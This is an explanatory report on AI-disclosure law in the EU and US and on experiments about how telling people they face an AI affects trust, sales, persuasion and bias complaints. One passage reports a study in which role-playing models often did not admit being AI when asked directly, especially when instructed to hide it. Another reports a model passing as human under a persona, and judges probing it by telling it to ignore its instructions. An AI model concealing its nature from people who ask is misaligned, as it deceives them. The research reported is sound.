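Until then, people in the EU depend mainly on the GDPR. When an organisation collects personal data from someone, Article 13 requires it to disclose any solely automated decision-making that has legal or similarly significant effects, and to give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. When the data come from another source, Article 14 requires similar disclosures, normally within one month.

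This duty is broader than the AI Act in one respect, because it covers automated decisions that use no AI, such as those based on a fixed points table. But it is narrower where people take part in the decision. If a loan officer genuinely weighs the model's score against other evidence, the decision is not solely automated and the duty does not apply. The SCHUFA judgment partly closes this gap by covering scores on which a lender draws strongly.

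| Situation in the EU | December 2026 | After Article 26 starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks a bank's chatbot about loans | Interaction disclosure | Interaction disclosure |
| A model alone refuses a loan | Notice of automated decision-making under the GDPR | The same, plus notice of use |
| A loan officer decides after weighing a model's score | No specific notice, unless the score largely determines the result | Notice of use |
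| A chatbot interviews a job applicant and a manager weighs another system's ranking | Interaction disclosure for the chatbot, but no specific notice of the ranking | Interaction disclosure and notice of use |

The last column assumes that the high-risk system is not exempt. For now, applicants are least likely to learn that a model was used when a human reviewer also handles their case. This is bad for detecting bias, because people often follow biased recommendations and a reviewer's presence may make applicants less suspicious.

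### Notice of use in the United States

US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but the notice need not mention that a model produced the decision. Other notice duties depend on the state and the type of decision.

California's privacy regulations also require businesses to notify people before using automated technology for a significant decision, with a compliance deadline of January 2027. The notice must explain the technology's purpose and people's rights, including any right to opt out. This is more useful than the description Colorado's new law will require after an adverse outcome, but the California rules don't cover technology that merely assists a human decision-maker.

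Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. It also forbids them to use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. The notice provision refers to employees, so it may not cover outside applicants.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to tell job candidates who live in the city that they will use an automated hiring tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess, at least ten business days before using it. A candidate who learns that the tool looks at gaps in employment could raise the issue before being rejected. Few employers appear to give this notice. Wright and colleagues found notices from only 13 of the 391 employers in their study, though some of the others may have had no tool to disclose.

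## What does telling people that they face an AI change?

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI can change their behaviour only if they did not already know. Lawmakers who require such a notice assume that people often mistake an AI for a human and would act differently if they knew. Experiments support both assumptions in some settings, but in a 2026 test with an openly machine-like chatbot, the notice made no measurable difference.

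### Recognising an AI without a notice

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person. Judges had five minutes per game, and the study covered 1,023 games with four systems. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. Judges who knew more about language models or who often used chatbots did not do reliably better. Most relied on small talk, but judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the other side to ignore its instructions.

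Newer models are harder to recognise. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed 3,824 people pairs of written answers about short stories, one from a person and one from a model, and scored how well they could tell the two apart on a scale where zero means guessing. When people had to pick the AI's answer, the score fell from 1.36 for GPT-4 to 0.77 for GPT-5. When they had to pick the human's, it fell from 1.10 to 0.27. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors was still right about 92.5% of the time with GPT-5, so the answers contained clues that people missed.

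Machines are easier to identify when they speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges were right about 84% of dialogues between a human and a machine, but wrong about 30% of dialogues between two humans.

A chatbot that makes no effort to pass as human is much easier to spot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 94% of people advised by a language model correctly identified it as an AI. Its messages were about four times as long as a human adviser's. But 53% of those with a human adviser also thought they had dealt with an AI. At these rates, someone who met both kinds of adviser equally often would be right only about 70% of the time. If every AI identified itself, people could also infer from the absence of a notice that they were dealing with a human.

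The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 503 British adults for *RealityTest* (2026), and 62.6% recalled being unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service.

### The early experiments

In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues reported in *Machines vs. Humans* on a field experiment in which either human workers or bots made scripted sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. The experiment took place in financial services, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Bots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

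That experiment does not show whether people would treat a human the same way if they thought he was a machine. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues tested this in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. About half of the participants played a person and the rest played a bot. In each group, the researchers told about half of the participants what their partner really was and told the rest the opposite.

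People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans. But they cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot, whatever it really was. Disclosing that a partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage, and participants did not overcome their prejudice as the game went on. Telling another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot like a human made essentially no difference.

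*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on trust in people who admit to using AI. Such an admission is closer to a notice that AI was used than to a chatbot introducing itself as AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Trust also fell among people who used AI often.

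### Tests with current chatbots

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann again found a penalty for admitting AI use, in a new experiment and a replication. They attribute it to a sense that people who use AI are departing from normal practice, less committed to the work and less authentic.

No one appears to have repeated Luo's sales experiment with a current chatbot. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a randomised trial of AI sales agents, cannot show the effect of disclosure because both agents identified themselves as AI in their greeting. The 79.7% figure therefore comes from phone bots that predate modern language models. Luo and colleagues found that customers with experience of AI reacted less strongly, which suggests that the effect may have shrunk since.

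The best recent test is about persuasion. In the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure duty took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). The table shows how far support for the policy moved on a 100-point scale.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
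|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A card and a permanent banner labelling the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label alone had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points. Disclosing the chatbot's aim halved its influence.

The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without it. Suppose that learning the truth would halve the chatbot's influence on someone who had taken it for a human. With 2% of people mistaken, the label would lower the average shift by only 0.02 × 6.3 = 0.13 points, far too little for this experiment to detect. The result is good evidence that labelling an obvious chatbot changes little, but almost no evidence about a bot that passes as human. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025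 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which a chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs about equally well whether people took it for a human or an AI. Persuasion may depend less on the speaker's identity than sales or cooperation do.

### Choice, benefit and the incentive to hide

Disclosure lets people decide whether to deal with a machine, but it can also leave them worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who cooperated more tended to earn more, so their distrust of bots that were disclosed as bots probably cost them money. It is less clear that disclosure hurt customers in the sales experiment. The fall in purchases measures the seller's loss, and a customer who hung up on the bot lost nothing if she did not need the product.

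Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider whether people might agree to let machines hide that they are machines if this gave better results. They think the people who deal with the machines must make that choice, but a bot cannot ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to accept a general policy in advance. They compare this with orchestras auditioning musicians behind a screen. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the screen protects the musicians from prejudice, whereas a hidden bot mainly benefits whoever runs it.

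Some people could lose out by avoiding an AI that would treat them better than a person would. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs to different interview formats, then had both recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores than on those based on the recruiters' scores. But recorded interviews with no interviewer present cut the share of applicants who continued by about half, and put off women more than men. The interview format caused this drop, not a notice about AI, but a separate experiment suggested that applicants saw the process as less fair. A notice that made applicants believe the same thing could drive away women whom the AI would have favoured.

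Firms have a reason to keep quiet about using AI if disclosure reduces sales or trust. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by someone else damages trust even more than admitting AI use, a risk they also stress in an article for the University of Arizona. Suppose that admitting it lowers customers' trust by 16% and exposure lowers it by 30%. Silence then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 16 ÷ 30, or about 53%. A firm that has to give notice faces a similar calculation when it decides how prominent to make the notice.

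The 2026 results suggest that when everyone already recognises a chatbot as one, a clear identity notice does the firm very little harm. Firms have a stronger incentive to conceal the chatbot's purpose, because participants who learned it found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported tougher penalties. The EU's interaction disclosure does not generally include the chatbot's purpose.

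### Wording, timing and repetition

People notice a prominent label. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of those who saw only the AI label remembered it. But 29.5% of the people who saw no label also reported seeing one, so recall can overstate how many people saw a notice. If people who miss a notice answer the same way, a notice that only 10% of people see would still have a recall rate of about 37% (10% + 0.295 × 90%). A regulator testing whether a notice works therefore needs a comparison group that isn't shown one.

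More detail has mixed effects. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared notices about AI use in news articles. Detailed notices reduced trust and subscriptions, while one-line notices left both about the same as no notice. Readers also checked sources more as the detail increased, which might suit a regulator better than a publisher. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less even when they said that they had used it only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output.

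Luo and colleagues found that firms lost fewer sales when they disclosed the AI later in the call. Firms in the EU cannot delay disclosure this way because they must notify people by the first interaction. There is less evidence on the effect of repeating the notice. The banner in the persuasion experiment stayed on screen throughout, but the researchers did not compare it with a single notice, and they warn that people may become used to such disclosures.

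Telling people they face an AI only when they ask is a poor substitute for a notice. *RealityTest* asked 784 people what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI, and only 31% of the replies were direct questions. Other people asked about the speaker's life, proposed a video call or did not probe at all. Direct questions were less common in dating scenarios, perhaps because asking could offend a human match.

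Even customers who ask directly whether they are talking to an AI often don't get a clear answer. One study put this question to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instruction about disclosure. The share of replies in which the model clearly said it was an AI ranged from 8% to 92%, and depended more on the wording of the question than on the choice of model. Adding an instruction to suppress disclosure brought even the best models below 30%. The effectiveness of a law that relies on the customer to ask, such as Utah's general rule, therefore depends heavily on how the deployer has set up the chatbot.

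### Does disclosure help people challenge bias?

No study appears to have measured whether people who know an AI is involved suspect, detect or contest unfair treatment more often than people who do not.

The closest experiments compare AI with human decision-makers, and suggest that a notice could even make people less alert to bias. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues described a company whose first screener gave women systematically lower ratings. Some participants read that the screener was an algorithm, and others that it was a human resources specialist. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the algorithm as less discriminatory than the specialist (80 against 89) and more objective (51 against 25). In a second study, with 770 people, outrage averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist.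 Participants in a later study were also less likely to hold the company legally liable when the screener was an algorithm.

These participants knew about the discrimination because they read in the story that an audit had found it. A real applicant knows only that she was refused. If she also assumes that software is objective, learning that an AI assessed her might make her less likely to question the result.

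Members of disadvantaged groups may react differently. Using existing data and four experiments, Sarial‐Abi and Giannetti (2026) found in *Like Human, Like Algorithm* that members of protected groups responded more negatively when an algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as a human would, including through proxies. A notice that only mentions AI does not reveal whether the algorithm sorts people this way.

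Complaints of discrimination are hard to interpret without knowing how people were treated. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to interviews with AI voice agents or human recruiters. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Jabarian told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that applicants interviewed by the AI reported half as much gender discrimination as those interviewed by humans. The AI may have treated women better, or applicants may have been slower to suspect a machine of discriminating.

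### The missing experiment

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to vary the notice and the bias independently. They could pay people to apply for simulated loans, with real money at stake. Half of the applicants would face a model that penalises women through career gaps, and the other half would face a model without that bias. A random half of each group would receive notice of use. Refused applicants could then say whether they suspected unfair treatment, request reasons or spend a few minutes on an appeal. A simulation avoids discriminating against real borrowers or withholding a notice that the law requires.

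Appeals would have to rise more under the biased model than under the fair one to show that the notice works, as these invented figures for women illustrate.

| Possible result | Appeals, fair model | Appeals, biased model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Notice makes everyone more suspicious | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Notice helps people detect bias | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

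The researchers would need about 1,500 refused women in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the last row from the first. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275 + 0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.05². They could add a group whose notice includes the approval rates for women and men, since such information helped reviewers more than explanations alone.

A field experiment is feasible too, because employers have already let researchers randomise thousands of real applicants. Every applicant would receive a notice, but its wording and timing would vary, and the researchers would count requests for reasons and formal complaints. They would also need the employer's decisions broken down by sex, to check whether the complaints came from the places where women fared worse.
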